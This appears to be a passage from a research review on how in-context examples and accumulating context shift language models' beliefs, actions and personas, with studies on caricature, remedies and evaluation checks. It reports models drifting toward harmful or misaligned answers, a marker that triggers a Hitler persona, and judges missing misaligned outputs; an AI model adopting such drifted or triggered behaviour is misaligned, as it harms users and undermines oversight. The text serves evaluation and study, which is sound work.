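In a long conversation, examples are only the beginning of the context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a task. In one condition, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question. In another, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the remaining conditions, which involved no deliberate persuasion, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched the subject on the web.

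They also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of action implied a view. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of stated views and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated views | Debate: actions | Reading: stated views | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
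| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Persuasion with relevant facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated views, the largest shift in the debate and persuasion tests. Web research usually changed stated views less than reading did, and changed GPT-5's by only 1.7%. Some answers would change if the models were simply asked again, so the smallest figures mean little. The debate figures may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose safety questions on which two models initially disagreed.

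Changes in behaviour were only loosely related to changes in stated belief. After a debate, Claude changed its actions more often than its stated views, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek did the reverse. In longer persuasion tests, stated views changed in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Even similar percentages of changed views and changed actions don't show that both changed on the same questions. A model that still gives the intended survey answers late in a conversation may therefore be acting differently.

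Leaving a sensitive subject out of the context may not prevent the model's answers about it from changing. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to the survey questions and found that the models' answers did not consistently shift less. This suggests that the overall slant of a text matters more than its specific claims, though the test used only two models and ten topics. Examples about family and religion might well affect answers about politics even if the examples never mention politics.

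A model can also drift from its usual assistant persona when nobody is trying to persuade it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that measures how close a model is to that persona. Coding and practical questions kept the models close to it. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it, and this drift predicted harmful or bizarre answers. Perspective demonstrations are meant to move a model away from its usual persona from the start, so it seems prudent to test them in emotional conversations too.

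### Caricature and flattening

A model answering as a member of a group can flatten the group by giving less varied answers than its members do, or it can exaggerate how far the group differs from others. These two errors are easy to confuse. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, found that GPT-4's simulations were most prone to caricature for political and marginalised groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports that model answers were less diverse than people's for every group and type of question it tested.

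Demographic labels may invite stereotyping because of where they occur in training text. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that a prompt mentioning a "40-year old Hispanic man" may lead a model to draw on blog posts about race as well as text written by such men. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models described Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas in less varied terms than personas of other ethnic groups, and used more words that set the group apart.

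Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured exaggeration with a stereotyping index:

stereotyping index = η² for the model − η² for people

Here η² is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of one and 40% of the other say yes. The difference between the groups accounts for only 4% of the variation. If the model's answers for the two groups are 95% and 5% yes, η² rises to 81%, and the index is 0.77. Half of all answers are "yes" in both cases, so a comparison of the combined populations would show a perfect match.

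Researchers gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, demographic labels and questions from the World Values Survey and an American survey. The models exaggerated group differences on most questions, and the larger ones were no better. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

Asking a model for a single answer can cause part of such a gap. If the model always gives each group's majority answer in the example above, η² is 100%, although every answer is "correct". A perfect majority match can therefore greatly exaggerate the differences between groups. But asking for single answers wasn't the only cause, since the exaggeration also appeared when Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked for a probability for each option.

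Their experiment used labels without examples. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave five models either a group's name alone or its name with five similar questions and the full spread of the group's answers to each. The examples brought every model except GPT-3.5 significantly closer to the group's actual answers. With the name alone, the models overstated Democrats' interest in books. On average, they put the share of Democrats "very unlikely" to read a given book at 13%, when it was actually 33%. Examples greatly reduced this gap. These models are old, and the result may not extend to examples that show only majority answers, because those leave out the disagreement a model needs to reproduce.

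Examples are less effective at making a model reflect individual people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 with 14 demographic details alone and 0.629 for random answers. The full set of answers helped somewhat with telling people apart, raising the correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.15 to 0.20. But the predictions varied less than people's real answers on 154 of 164 outcomes.

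The full record included the demographic details, so the model may have relied on them and made little use of the rest. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models' predictions of personality test answers often stayed close to population averages, even when their average error was low.

### Which remedies help

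Instructions work best against harmful answers. Liu and colleagues prompted Gemini to continue the harmful pattern in the examples, which made 40% to 56% of its answers misaligned. When a system message marked the examples as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each test were misaligned, and the model could still use facts that appeared only in the marked text. A prompt could similarly present survey answers as records of what respondents said and ask for a prediction. Asking for a prediction was also the best way to use a country's name with most of the newer models. Nobody has yet shown that this approach limits the side effects of survey examples, and it suits forecasting better than an assistant meant to adopt the respondents' outlook.

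There is no comparable evidence that a safety instruction reduces caricature. A model can exaggerate the difference between two parties' trust in banks without breaking any safety rule. More varied examples are more promising, especially if they show how a group's members disagree. Adding more information about a person didn't restore the missing variety in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

Examples added to offset the effect of others should have the same format as them. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with ordinary assistant answers and put a marker around only the facts. The model then took on Hitler's persona mainly when the new question also had the marker. Similarly, adding chat-style examples to balance survey-style ones might leave the model's survey-style answers as skewed as before.

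Starting a new conversation removes whatever built up in the old one, unless a memory feature carries it over. But side effects of the examples themselves return with every prompt that contains the examples.

### Checks to run

Each check needs a comparison with the same model given no examples and, ideally, given another group's examples. The checks are worth repeating after adding even a few examples, because Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour can change slowly at first and then suddenly.

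1. Ask questions on subjects the examples don't mention, such as health, money and relationships, before and after adding the examples. Use several hundred answers. If 1% of answers are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.
2. Ask safety questions, including harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, to detect both lost and excessive refusals. People should read some of the answers that an automatic judge has passed. In one audit of 80 answers by Liu and colleagues, the judge found 14 misaligned answers and missed another 20.
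3. Choose questions on which the group is divided, and compare the model's spread of answers with the group's. Calculate the stereotyping index if survey data are available for more than one group. A model that merely copies "agree" from its examples will also do badly here.
4. Repeat a selection of these questions after ten or more turns of ordinary conversation, and again after an emotional one. Include tasks in which the model has to choose an action, as well as questions about its views. The model without examples should go through the same conversations, because base models prompted with single-turn examples already give weaker answers from the second turn on.
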